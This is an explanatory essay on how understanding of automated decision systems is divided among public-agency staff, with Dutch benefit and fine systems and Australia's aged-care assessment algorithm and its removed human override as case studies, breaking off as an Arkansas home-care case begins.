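# How Understanding of Decision Algorithms Is Divided Among Public-Agency Staff

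## Who in a public agency needs to know what about an algorithm

Public agencies use decision systems to set benefits, impose fines, rank people by risk and choose whom to inspect. A decision system is software that makes, recommends or ranks official decisions about people, together with the procedure around it. Some systems are rule-based, meaning that people wrote the rules, as with a points table or a benefit formula. Others use a learned model, in which a statistical or machine-learning method has fitted the scoring rule to past data. With both types, different groups of staff decide what the system is for, check it against the law, write and repair the software, and meet the people it affects. None of them needs to know the whole system to do their daily work, so knowledge of it can stay divided for years before someone has to explain a wrong result.

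### One decision and the people behind it

*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) describes how the Social Insurance Bank, which pays Dutch child benefit and had just under two million claimants, handles a claim. When a municipality registers a birth, the Bank receives the data and its software prepares an application. The parents check it, and in standard situations they do nothing more. In 2014 the software decided 77% of cases. Civil servants decided the rest, which were cases the system had flagged as a possible fraud risk and international cases for which the database lacked the data. The software then adjusts the entitlement and the amount when the child turns 6 or 12, and the parents see the underlying decision only if they ask for it.

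Suppose one of those parents telephones because the payment after a child's sixth birthday looks too low. The worker who answers has operating knowledge, which means she knows how to enter data and act on the output. She can open the file, read out the amount and correct an address. To explain the amount, she needs case-level understanding, or knowledge of why the system gave this result for this person. Perhaps the municipal record has the wrong date of birth. Finding out whether the same error has affected other families requires system-level understanding, or knowledge of the system's rules, data, error rates and limits across all cases. Someone must also have legal understanding, which means knowing what the law requires of the decision and whether the system meets it.

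This fourfold division is a working tool for comparing cases, not an established classification, and its categories overlap. Someone who understands the system as a whole can often work out a single case, given the file and a few hours. The reverse is much less likely, since a caseworker may understand a hundred individual results without knowing how often the system errs.

In the case of the parent's complaint, different people in the agency hold the four kinds of understanding. The telephone worker is a frontline worker, an official or contractor who applies the system to individual people. She usually has operating knowledge and, after some years, a feel for individual cases. The policy owner, the unit or manager who decides what the system is for and what its rules should achieve, can explain why the amount should rise with age, but typically sees totals and budgets and seldom a single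 file. The agency's lawyer knows the statute but may never have looked at the tables the software uses to apply it. The technical maintainer, who builds, changes or repairs the system, knows how the rules actually run, at least in her own part of the software. She can often reconstruct a case from the logs, but may not know whether the statute permits what she finds there.

If the parent objects formally, the file goes to an appeals officer, who needs to understand both the case and the law and has to get the technical part of the explanation from the maintainer. Later, an outside auditor can sample many files and estimate error rates that nobody inside the agency knows, but the auditor works from records and knows little about how staff behave when the queue is long.

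An agency may have no one who understands a decision system as a whole. Zouridis and colleagues examined two systems, one for child benefit and one for assessing income tax, and found that the content of the decision rules was "virtually untraceable" in both. Even IT experts could not separate the rules from the administrative process around them, because the software was old, staff had added to it over many years, and the digital forms that citizens filled in contained further rules. Both systems were fairly simple calculators that did not use machine learning.

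Correcting a result is a separate problem from explaining it. The parent might well win an override, which replaces the system's result with a human decision. But Zouridis and colleagues also report that most IT systems cannot easily apply a decision retroactively. If the system has already stored a decision as a code, staff may be unable to delete the code and can only attach a note saying it is inaccurate. Meanwhile, the Bank's decision has gone to the body that pays a means-tested supplement, whose computers have started processing it.

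### How discretion moved from the counter to the software

Officials once made such decisions themselves, and a long tradition of research treats them as the real makers of policy. Michael Lipsky, an American political scientist, made this argument in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). He wrote about public employees, such as welfare workers, police officers and teachers, who deal with citizens face to face and have substantial discretion, the legal power to choose between outcomes after weighing a person's circumstances. Rules never fit every case and time is always short, so these workers invent routines for coping. Lipsky argued that their routines and decisions together become the policy, so it makes little sense to look for policy only in legislatures or the offices of senior administrators.

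The official Lipsky described might be unfair, but she knew the reasons for her decisions because she understood each case in the act of deciding it.

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how officials at the Dutch State Student Grants Department used to judge each applicant's talent and need. They often knew the students from one year to the next and sometimes rang them to ask how they were doing. They could also decide that a girl should get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. When the head of the department saw a student arrive by car, he concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education.

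The department began to mechanise in the mid-1960s. At first the computers stored data and printed the officials' decisions. But to automate one step, the department had to standardise the steps before it, which left officials less room for judgement. By the early 1980s they could do little except accept or reject the computer's proposed decision, and in practice they pressed a button to accept it. A new Student Finance Act in 1986 set out the assessment in detail. Form processors replaced the allocating officers, and a person assessed an application only if the student objected. The agency reorganised again from about 1996, and the form processors also began to disappear as students entered their own data.

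Bovens and Zouridis use Lipsky's term, street-level bureaucracy, for the starting point. They call the button-pressing stage a screen-level bureaucracy and the end point a system-level bureaucracy, in which staff handle individual cases only when a citizen complains. Their central claim is that discretion survived these changes but moved to the system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts who turn a statute into a program. These people have to define the statute's vague terms precisely enough for a program to apply them, and their choices determine what people receive, as the grants officer's choices once did.

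Their account gives too little weight to the administrative court's decision not to accept the way the designers of the student finance system had interpreted the rules on travel expenses in the algorithm. When a grants officer misreads a rule, only her own applicants are affected, but a designer's misreading affects every student to whom the rule applies. It can also be hard to notice, because the algorithm applies it consistently.

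Traffic fines changed in a similar way. Before 1990, a Dutch prosecutor could reduce a fine if the driver showed convincingly that a road sign had been missing. After the law changed, cameras and a central collection agency took over and the fine became fixed. According to Bovens and Zouridis, nobody could then reduce it for a missing sign because the law did not allow it and the organisation had no means of doing it. These obstacles often occur together, but they need different remedies. A new law can give workers discretion, but workers who already have it and cannot enter their decisions need a new screen.

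The change brought gains. An expert system, a program that applies coded expertise to a case, is not influenced by details an official might notice, such as who came by car. Research by Groothuis and Svensson, which Bovens and Zouridis cite, found that the legal quality of decisions improved greatly where such systems fully supported them. It also found that most errors occurred where the system gave only partial support and officials relied on it too heavily. This is an early example of automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output even when other information shows it is wrong. Bovens and Zouridis concluded that the screen-level arrangement, in which a person still nominally decides, might be the worst of the three.

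The argument rests on two Dutch cases and applies only to large "decision-making factories" that process thousands of similar files. The shift is expected where the law has an if/then structure, the organisation is large and centralised, and managers who want efficiency back the legal experts and system designers. Front-line staff who cannot change a rule can still choose how to enter facts, and later research qualified the claim that they had lost their discretion. In 2020, Zouridis and colleagues, with Marlies van Eck as a new co-author, described a study of inspectors who behaved strategically to protect their room for judgement. They also cited Jorna and Wagenaar, who concluded that discretion at the operational level had become hidden but had not shifted at all.

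The 2020 revision nevertheless strengthens the main thesis and extends it to data analysts, who now look for patterns across all files to work out which tax returns to check, which debts are worth pursuing, and which small nudges change behaviour. They don't decide individual cases, but they influence who gets attention. The computer decided about 90% of the roughly 11 million Dutch tax returns submitted each year, and fraud-risk rules selected the rest for an official to examine. Officials had discretion over the returns they examined but no say in which ones they received.

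### Three reasons why staff cannot see inside

If designers hold the discretion, other staff need some way to find out what the designers have done. The sociologist Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), distinguished three sources of opacity that are often confused. The first is deliberate secrecy, where a company protects a product or an agency hides its fraud-detection rules from fraudsters. The second is lack of technical skill, since most people cannot read code. The third is the complexity of learned models. When a model combines a very large number of variables in ways that no person designed, even someone with the code, the data and the training to read both may be unable to explain in human terms why it gave a particular result.

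Each source of opacity affects different staff in an agency. Secrecy can keep the policy owner and the lawyer from seeing a contractor's formula, and a better contract would fix that. Lack of technical skill affects nearly everyone except the maintainer. Training, now the subject of several legal duties, can help, as can a plain-language account of the rules. The complexity of a learned model prevents even the maintainer from understanding it. Publishing the model's code does little for a caseworker, who needs an explanation of one result.

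Burrell was writing about machine learning, and her scheme fits older systems less well. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) classifies the American benefit platforms ACCESS in Florida, TIERS in Texas and CalWIN in California as hand-coded systems, in which software rules encode administrative policy. A person can in principle inspect such rules, but the same paper warns that even an inspectable model, such as a regression with thousands of variables or a decision tree with very many branches, can easily become too complex for a person to follow. The Dutch child benefit software fits none of the three headings well. The IT experts had access and skill, and there was no learned model. They could not understand the software because it had been patched for decades, a problem that no disclosure rule or training course would have fixed.

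### The economic case for dividing knowledge

There is a good economic argument against teaching everyone in an agency everything. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, modelled an organisation as a group of people who solve problems, in which both learning and finding the person who already knows the answer are costly. Under those conditions, the natural arrangement is a hierarchy in which production workers learn the common problems and refer the exceptional ones to specialists.

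Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2014) restate the mathematics in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*. A worker learns to solve problems in order from the most common to the rarest, up to a point z. F(z) is the share of incoming problems she can solve, and 1 − F(z) is the share she must refer. If each unit of knowledge costs c to learn, a worker on her own produces F(z) − cz, net of learning costs. She should stop learning where f(z), the frequency of the next problem, has fallen to c, because rarer problems come up too seldom to justify the cost of learning them.

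Now give her a specialist to ask. Each worker meets one problem per period, and answering one referral takes a fraction h of the specialist's period. With n workers to support, the specialist spends h × n × (1 − F(z)) of the period answering, and that cannot exceed the whole of it:

1 ≥ h · n · (1 − F(z))

A specialist whose time is fully used can support n = 1/[h(1 − F(z))] caseworkers, where h is the fraction of a period each referral takes and 1 − F(z) is the share of cases referred. If caseworkers refer 10% of cases and a referral takes half a period, n = 1/(0.5 × 0.1) = 20. For example, twenty caseworkers who each handle one case a day together refer two cases a day, and each referral takes the specialist half a day.

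This saves a lot of learning, since one person's expertise serves twenty. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg quote the economist Harold Demsetz: "Direction substitutes for education". In their model's best arrangement, the knowledge of different layers does not overlap, because any overlap means learning the same thing twice. The evidence they describe comes from businesses, such as French firms and American law firms, but the reasoning applies easily to a benefits office. A public agency therefore has sensible reasons to tolerate much of the ignorance among its staff.

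The problem is the model's assumption that a worker who meets a problem she cannot solve knows that she cannot solve it, even if she does not know what kind of problem it is or who has the answer. That is reasonable in a factory, where a robot that nobody can program stands idle. It is much less reasonable where software has already produced an answer. A wrong benefit amount looks the same on the screen as a right one, so the worker may not realize there is a problem.

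An invented example shows the size of the difference. An agency's system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 300 of them, or 3%, wrong. Frontline workers notice and flag one wrong result in five, which is 60, and specialists correct every one. The other 240 errors stand, so the error rate falls only from 3% to 2.4%. Doubling the number of specialists or halving the time each referral takes would still leave 240 errors. Teaching workers to notice two wrong results in five would leave 180, a much larger improvement than any other change to the referral system would bring.

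Suppose the workers also refer 940 correct results that puzzled them, bringing referrals to the 10% of the earlier calculation. The specialists would then be busy all day and find a fault in 6% of the results they see, so they would have no reason to suspect that there are another 240 faulty results either.

The same gap leads managers to misread their own figures. In the model, the referral rate falls only when workers learn more, but in an agency it may also fall because workers have stopped questioning the output. If the rate drops from 10% to 5%, the formula gives one specialist for every forty workers instead of one for every twenty. On a staffing sheet, this looks like progress in either case.

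Agencies need a way to catch errors that their staff do not recognise. An auditor can check a random sample, or citizens can report errors themselves. Agencies rely heavily on citizens' reports. Zouridis and colleagues found that system-level bureaucracies expect these reports and treat them as a way to improve the data. This safeguard is weak when citizens do not receive the decision unless they ask for it, as with Dutch child benefit at ages 6 and 12.

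### Formal and real authority

Divided knowledge also changes who controls decisions. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, a superior can overrule a subordinate at any time, but does better to accept the subordinate's proposal if the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same thing. The subordinate then decides in practice, although the superior keeps the formal right to do so.

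The Dutch agency that collects traffic fines fits this description closely. According to Zouridis and colleagues, it deliberately placed a small group of software developers in a separate building within walking distance of the main operation. The developers come up with ideas for new applications and changes, and periodically present them to the managers, who decide. Zouridis and colleagues conclude that the developers steer much of the software development, although they have no formal authority and a minister or senior manager must still approve any new application or link between agencies. How much control this gives the minister or manager depends on how well they understand what they are approving. Zouridis and colleagues say that the relations between engineers, analysts and managers need more empirical research.

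Aghion and Tirole's superior defers willingly, but managers had little choice in the French state-owned industrial monopoly studied by the sociologist Michel Crozier. Rules governed almost everything in its factories except machine breakdowns. Only the maintenance crews could repair the machines, so they decided how and when to do it, and nobody could make them do otherwise as long as they appeared to follow the rules. In *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems*, Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues (2020) apply Crozier's study to software and argue that discretion in algorithmic systems likewise gathers wherever uncertainty about the algorithm's operation remains. On that view, a stricter rulebook shifts discretion to whoever can deal with the cases it doesn't cover.

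Knowledge alone does not bring real authority, however. Crozier's mechanics could also stop a production line. A frontline worker who sees that a benefit is wrong cannot correct it if her software accepts no override and her managers do not act on her referrals.

### Accountability when many people contribute

When a wrong decision comes to light, someone outside the agency will want an explanation. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a superior. The actor is obliged to explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Under this definition, an agency that publishes its code is transparent, but it is not accountable unless someone can question it and act on the answers.

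In an earlier account, Bovens (2005) wrote that the forum first receives information about the performance of tasks, outcomes or procedures, often followed by justifications when something has failed. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* adds that the accountability process takes place essentially after the event, and quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who describes it as beginning with establishing facts and assigning causality. An official who never had system-level understanding will struggle at this first stage, and may have nothing to say even if she is willing to answer.

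A principal-agent problem arises when one party acts for another who cannot fully observe what it does. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) treats agencies and firms that design or run algorithmic systems as agents of the public, which typically sees the outputs but not the judgements and compromises behind them. The same problem occurs inside the agency, where a minister depends on a department, the department on its IT unit, and the IT unit perhaps on a contractor. The forum puts its questions to the minister, who is furthest from the people who can answer them. Bovens and Zouridis had already asked in 2002 to whom developers were accountable for how they turned legislation into decision trees. Their proposals, such as parliamentary review of the digital translation and public access to the decision rules, were attempts to create a forum where none existed.

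Dennis Thompson called the underlying problem "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). When many officials contribute to an outcome in many ways, it is hard even in principle to say who is responsible for it. Thompson wanted to judge officials individually rather than blame whoever stood at the top or the organisation as a whole. He held an official responsible if her acts or omissions helped to cause the outcome and she did not act in ignorance or under compulsion.

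Decision systems make those two conditions harder to meet. The maintainer who coded a formula did not know that it broke the law, the lawyer did not know the formula, and the frontline worker may have seen the harm but could not change the result. Thompson would have to take each of their excuses seriously, and the excuses come from the same division of labour that made the agency efficient. But ignorance is a weaker excuse for a manager who left warnings unread than for one who never received any, so it matters a great deal who told whom, and when.

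Each case raises four questions. Who had which of the four kinds of understanding described above? Who could change the result, formally and in practice? Who found the error, and was it their job to look for it? Who had to answer for the error, to whom, and with what consequences?

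## Aged-care assessors in Australia who cannot change the result

Since 1 November 2025, an algorithm has set the level of ongoing home care that the Australian government will fund for an older person. An assessor visits the applicant, asks the questions and records the answers, but is not allowed to change the level, even when she judges it clinically wrong. Dutch student-grants officials in the early 1980s, by contrast, could reject the computer's proposal, though in practice they accepted it.

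The home-care program, Support at Home, started on the same day as the Aged Care Act 2024. The federal Department of Health, Disability and Ageing owns the policy and the software, the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), but the assessors who meet the applicants work for contracted organisations. The department awarded these organisations five-year contracts worth A$1.5 billion in December 2024, according to the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) in *Aged care single assessment system*.

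### From the interview to a funding level

The process starts with a referral, which may come from the applicant, a doctor or a hospital. An assessor then usually visits the person at home. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Assessor Portal User Guide 6* (2026), non-clinical assessors can complete home support assessments and clinical assessors can complete comprehensive ones. Assessors type the answers into an online portal, record them in an app that uploads them later, or write them on a paper form and copy them into the portal after the visit.

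The questions cover physical, cognitive and psychosocial needs. The assessor can also use 11 validated tools, which are standard tests or questionnaires that researchers have checked for accuracy. Many of them apply only to people who meet certain criteria.

The classification algorithm then processes her entries in three layers. Officials described these layers in notes for assessors, which the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom of information law in *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026). The first layer identifies what the person can and cannot do. The second assesses how well the person's needs are already being met. The third adds "compounding factors", which make someone's care more complex than that of other people with similar abilities and help. The result is one of eight Support at Home levels, a place in the separate Commonwealth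 Home Support Program, or a finding that the person is ineligible for ongoing home support.

A hypothetical applicant, an 84-year-old widow, cannot shower alone, has memory problems, and has a daughter who comes every morning to help. Her difficulty with showering belongs in the first layer and her daughter's help in the second. Her memory problems might count in the third. If the daughter is about to move away and the assessor doesn't ask about this, the second layer will include help that the widow will soon lose, and no one will be able to tell from the result that the question wasn't asked.

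The department insists that the tool is not artificial intelligence, and ANAO calls the algorithm rules-based. Both descriptions are accurate for the first two layers, whose criteria appear in section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025. But an official explained in an internal email of 19 October 2025 that the third layer consists of regression equations, which add up factors using weights fitted to data. The Rules do not specify these equations, so outsiders could not look them up in the law. By the definitions in the opening section, the IAT therefore combines a rule-based system with something close to a small learned model.

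The level determines the person's annual budget. Mable's *What do Support at Home classifications mean?* lists the amounts that applied from 1 November 2025. Mable is a commercial care platform, but its lowest and highest figures match other published accounts. The last column below is calculated by subtraction.

| Level | Annual budget (A$) | Increase over the level below (A$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,731.00 | – |
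| 2 | 16,034.45 | 5,303.45 |
| 3 | 21,965.70 | 5,931.25 |
| 4 | 29,696.40 | 7,730.70 |
| 5 | 39,697.40 | 10,001.00 |
| 6 | 48,114.30 | 8,416.90 |
| 7 | 58,148.15 | 10,033.85 |
| 8 | 78,106.35 | 19,958.20 |

If the widow needs level 5 and the algorithm assigns level 4, she loses about A$10,000 of care a year, a quarter of the budget she should have had. Someone who needs level 8 but is assigned level 7 loses almost twice as much. The department published new amounts from 1 July 2026 and can change them each July with indexation.

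A second algorithm assigns a priority category, which affects how long the person waits for funding. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, reported one family's complaint about this ranking. *Aide à domicile* (Social Mag, 2026) recounts that their mother had a progressive neurological disease and high needs, and that the system gave her a wait of ten to eleven months. An applicant assigned the right level can therefore still be harmed by a wrong priority.

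### How the override disappeared

The department trialled the tool for three months from April 2023, producing 22,002 assessments. It then asked Taylor Fry, a consulting firm, whether the data were good enough for building a classification system. The firm's report, which is among the released papers, assessed the data mainly for a system that would run alongside human funding assessments in 2024–25. The reviewers thought it prudent to run any such system for a period before it affected funding. They did not review the modelling, and it was outside their scope to say whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker.

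They also found gaps in the data. Fewer than 3% of participants completed the two incontinence scales or the depression scale, probably because few people met the criteria for them. Assessors rarely used the cognition tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them to. Some critics now suspect that the algorithm underestimates cognitive needs. The shortage of cognition data could have contributed to this, although the review did not test whether it did.

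The department then removed assessors' power to override the algorithm. Officials told a Senate inquiry that this was decided in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, which came out in May 2024, as The Medical Republic reported in *What are human assessors good for*. Yet the department's workforce guide of May 2025 still allowed assessors to accept or adjust the algorithm's results, and encouraged them to consider the older person's goals, according to HelloCare (2025), an aged-care news site. By then the department had published its *Consultation draft Aged Care Rules 2025* (2025), which included a section 81-10 on classification levels and criteria for ongoing home support. For about a year, then, assessors worked from guidance that did not reflect a decision already made at a higher level.

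Emails from October 2025 show officials working on the question with less than three weeks to go. On 14 October a senior official circulated points "on override", under which assessment delegates, who have the legal power to approve services, would decide each classification but would have to follow criteria in the rules. On 19 and 20 October officials were still discussing example scenarios and draft instructions, and one warned that the instructions "still run into the authority issue". The department blacked out most of this exchange before release, so the legal advice behind it is not public.

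On 31 October, the day before the new Act took effect, the department planned to publish a revised assessment manual and prepared a script for phone calls to the assessment organisations. Assessors could still override the tool to recommend residential care or certain short-term services, such as end-of-life care. They could not use the override to change someone's level of ongoing home support, for example from level 3 to level 4. According to the script, this was because the criteria in section 81-10 did not allow a level different from the tool's outcome. Officials had also prepared to tell anyone who asked that assessors could not override the outcome for First Nations people, but should consider using culturally appropriate tools within the IAT.

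The override function stayed on the screen, but assessors had no authority to use it. If they used it anyway, the software would prompt them for a reason. The department said it would monitor such uses and raise improper ones with the assessor's employer as part of contract management, though it promised to be "supportive and educational" at first. The Dutch traffic-fine agency, by contrast, had lacked both the legal authority and the means to reduce a fine.

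In November 2025 the department issued the *Statement on automated administration actions* (2025), a notice required by the Act. It described classification for ongoing home support as automated, and other classification decisions, except those for ongoing residential care, as made by the assessor delegate. A month earlier, officials had written that delegates would make these decisions "in practice". If a delegate must approve whatever the algorithm produces, the difference hardly matters to the applicant, but it matters a lot to a lawyer because someone has to be the decision-maker when a person challenges the decision.

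### What an assessor could say to a person who asked why

Suppose the widow's daughter asks the assessor why her mother received level 4. The assessor can go through the answers she recorded, and if one is wrong, a delegate can request a correction within 42 days of the decision. The assessor can also describe the three layers in general terms, point to the criteria in section 81-10, and tell the daughter that her mother has 28 days to ask the department to reconsider.

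She could not work out the third layer, at least before October 2026, because the equations were not in the Rules. She therefore could not reliably tell an error in her own entries from a fault in the weights. This mattered because the department attributed wrong results to what assessors had entered. Monique Ryan, an independent member of parliament, replied that the department had "missed the point", as The Medical Republic reported in *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. Poor entries surely cause some wrong results. But an assessor who checks her entries, finds them correct and still thinks the level is too low has found something the department needs to know, and after 1 November she could no longer record it by overriding the level.

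The older person knows even less than the assessor about how the result was reached. The department's *Support at Home program classifications and budgets* (2026) lists what the assessment outcome contains: a summary of needs and goals, the classification, the budget and the approved services. It does not list an explanation of how the answers led to the classification. Many people appeal without knowing the reasoning behind their score, as Hindustan Times reported in *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*.

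Some of the tool's designers had not expected it to be used this way. One of them, Lynda Henderson, said she felt "fury" that it had become a prescriptive algorithm. She objects to how the tool is used, and she could be right even if every equation is sound. A crude score is acceptable when the questionnaire helps a clinician organise what she sees, because she will correct the score in unusual cases, but when the score is final, the questionnaire has to cover everything that matters.

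The department had the widest view of the system, but there is no public evidence that it knew what care people needed after assessment or whether the services they received led to good outcomes. Following people to find this out would be the strongest test of an assessment tool. According to the same article, the designers of the classification instead used experts' estimates of the support a person would need, given the answers. This is a reasonable way to start, but it makes the algorithm, at best, an imitation of expert judgement, which is an awkward basis for forbidding an expert to disagree with it.

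In 2026 the department relaxed the rules but still did not let assessors override the result. It began an initiative to show assessors how their entries contribute to the classification. It also let them amend an assessment after seeing the result, as The Medical Republic described in *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*. Delegates can see both the original and the revised outcome. The department said it aimed to capture all the relevant information, and the change would work well in the case of the daughter who is about to move away. But an assessor who knows which answers raise the level and can change them afterwards can also reach the result she wants by rewording the facts, which would be harder to audit than an open override with a written reason.

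### The Ombudsman's findings

The Ombudsman announced an investigation in April 2026, after months of complaints. The Australian Human Rights Commission supported it in *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) and called human oversight, transparency and review essential. The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published his report on 26 October 2026 and found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably.

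Anderson's most serious finding was that the department "did not, and may still not, understand" important parts of its own legal framework, as Orange City Life quoted him in *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. He added that it had also not understood what framework it was meant to create. The emails of October 2025 fit this finding. In the division of labour described earlier, the policy owner can rely on lawyers for the law only if it knows which question to ask them. Here the question was whether a person or a program made the decision, and the answer in the October guidance differed from the one in May.

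Anderson also said the IAT would remain a "technological black box" unless the department made it more transparent, according to EconoTimes in *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). A year earlier, the official who described the regression equations had written that the algorithm was "not a black box model", so independent experts could examine it. Both statements can be true, because the official meant that someone with the equations could follow them, while Anderson meant that the public did not have them. In Burrell's terms, this opacity comes from secrecy rather than complexity, so publishing the equations can remove it.

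The official was discussing a recommendation of the royal commission on Robodebt, Australia's earlier automated debt scheme. The commission had recommended a clear way to seek review, plain-language explanations and public access to business rules and algorithms. Anderson found that the department had complied neither with this recommendation nor with another for a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. The department had published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, twenty days before his report. He welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce an assessment result. This is a good practical test, because an independent analyst who can enter the widow's answers and get level 4 can then change one answer at a time and show the family what made the difference.

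Anderson also found that the department had not ensured that assessment organisations met the quality controls in their contracts, as UA.News relayed from The Guardian in *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*. Nor had it verified that all assessors held the required clinical qualifications. Anderson criticised the department for making too little use of complaints to detect faults. This neglect mattered more once assessors could no longer override a level, because complaints and review requests became more important as signs of disagreement.

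The report made ten recommendations. The central one was to change the law to let assessment delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. According to press accounts, the report also recommended a comprehensive review of the assessment legislation and the rules behind the algorithm, an independent clinical evaluation, clearer explanations of how to seek review, and stronger audits.

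Anderson raised serious questions about results that appeared inappropriate, but he did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically right or establish how often people received a wrong one. His report therefore does not prove that the algorithm underfunds people. But the department also lacks the evidence it needs, because it would have to know the error rate to defend a system with no override.

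### The case for a fixed rule

The department argues that aged-care funding is limited, so funding one person at too high a level leaves less for others. It describes standardisation as a way to allocate support consistently and equitably, and in its notes for assessors it promised the same funding to people with similar characteristics and functional needs. Sam Rae, the aged care minister, has said that under the previous system A$4 billion went to the wrong people or in the wrong amounts. *How computers decide who gets care*, published by Open Forum, says this may well be true.

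There are good reasons not to let assessors change the result. An assessor sits in someone's living room, often with anxious relatives, and isn't responsible for funding the care. If she can raise the level, she will feel pressure to do so, and families who know how to press will probably gain most. Some assessors are also more generous than others, so two widows with the same needs could receive different budgets without either finding out. A fixed rule protects people from this inconsistency, even though they will never notice the protection.

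The department also denies that it left assessors without a role. Assessors use clinical judgement when they interview the person, choose among the validated tools and record what they find. They still help prepare the support plan and approve some services, within the limits of the classification. To support the rules, the department cited the 22,000 trial assessments of 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that informed changes to the classification algorithm. It has promised to monitor outcomes and update the algorithm.

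Anderson replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. He found no meaningful consultation on the current model. A large sample doesn't solve this problem. When Taylor Fry reviewed the 2023 data, it considered that the department might still have a human make the final funding decision, and it gave no opinion on whether a system could work without one. The 2024–25 assessments are better evidence about the rules because the department used them to adjust the algorithm, but they also came before the Act under which assessors lost the override.

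The argument from consistency has a further weakness. The algorithm gives identical entries the same result, but people with the same needs may not get identical entries. If assessors vary in how they interview, and some lack the required qualifications, the variation moves from the decision to the data. The department implicitly accepts this when it attributes wrong results to assessors entering the wrong answers. Consistency also doesn't prevent errors in the algorithm itself. If the weights put everyone with a certain kind of dementia one level too low, they are all treated equally but get too little care.

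A limited override could keep most of the benefit. The software already prompted assessors for a reason when they overrode a result, so the department could have counted overrides, compared assessors and looked for clusters. Fifty assessors raising the level for the same kind of patient would suggest a fault in the rules, whereas one assessor raising it for nearly everyone would more likely be at fault herself. The department lost this source of information about its own algorithm when it closed the override for ongoing home support.

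### Reviews, bills and a route for exceptional cases

By late March 2026, about 800 people had asked for a review of their Support at Home assessment. If assessments continued at the 2024–25 pace of roughly 17,000 a month, that would be about one request for every hundred assessments. The rate among people with a home-support classification is probably higher, because some assessments do not result in one. The rate reveals little about accuracy, because people who received too much have no reason to complain, and many who received too little will not know it or will be too ill to pursue it. The trend is more informative, with Liao reporting in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that review requests had risen nearly sixfold.

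The government has made concessions in stages. A change in June 2026 helped people in what HelloCare (2026) called "genuinely absurd situations", but assessors still could not override the algorithm. In July the government announced that assessors would be able to refer apparently wrong decisions to the department, but Anderson doubted that this was enough. On 16 October the government announced a stronger review route for some decisions, and it expects a route for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027. Ageing Australia, an industry body, welcomed planned legislation that would let humans intervene when a classification or priority is clearly incorrect.

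Under these routes, the assessor who sees an error cannot correct it herself. She may notice within minutes that level 4 is too low, but she has to persuade an official who has never met the widow. This keeps decisions more consistent than a free override would, but how well it works depends on whether assessors refer cases, whether there are enough officials to handle them, and how "exceptional" is interpreted. When Anderson recommended that delegates be able to substitute a decision, the department "noted" the recommendation and pointed to its narrower escalation process for complex cases. An ombudsman can question an agency and publish a judgement, but the agency does not have to follow his recommendations, so any consequences have to come from ministers or parliament.

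A Senate bill would restore human oversight of the assessments. A petition supporting this change, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, claims that the Senate has passed the bill and that the government is blocking it in the House of Representatives. This is a campaign's account of its opponents, so it deserves some caution. In November 2026, a Senate committee's interim report called for immediate changes to the law to let assessors override the algorithm (Yesil, 2026, *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*).

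According to Yesil, the committee also found that flawed scoring in the IAT causes severe delays in care and drives up costs. Anderson made no claim that strong, and the tool is unlikely to be the only cause. In October 2025, before the algorithm's levels became binding, about 113,150 people were already waiting for an assessment, for an average of 53.5 days. In a *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026), the Inspector-General of Aged Care blamed harm to older people on flaws in the IAT, but also on long waits, co-payments and rising service prices.

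The government has also announced an independent review of both the classification and the priority mechanisms, with a report due in parliament in the first half of 2027. To settle the dispute over the override, the reviewers would need to have qualified clinicians assess a random sample of people without seeing the algorithm's result, and then compare the clinicians' results with the algorithm's. Neither the trial nor the Ombudsman did this. Two clinicians should also separately assess some of the same people. If the clinicians disagree with each other as often as they disagree with the algorithm, the department's case for a fixed rule becomes much stronger. If they agree with each other and the algorithm gives many people a lower level than they do, the assessors were right to object.

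## Home-care cuts in Arkansas and the contractors who held the formula

In January 2016, the Arkansas Department of Human Services began using an algorithm to set disabled people's weekly hours of home care. An international group of health researchers had designed the method, and a software company had programmed it. When people asked why they had lost hours, the department could tell them very little. The Australian department, by contrast, owned the software that set home-care levels and could publish the equations whenever it chose.

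The care came through Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans on low incomes, which states run under federal rules. About 8,000 elderly or disabled people in Arkansas used its ARChoices program for help with tasks such as dressing, bathing and preparing meals, according to Davis in *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit*.

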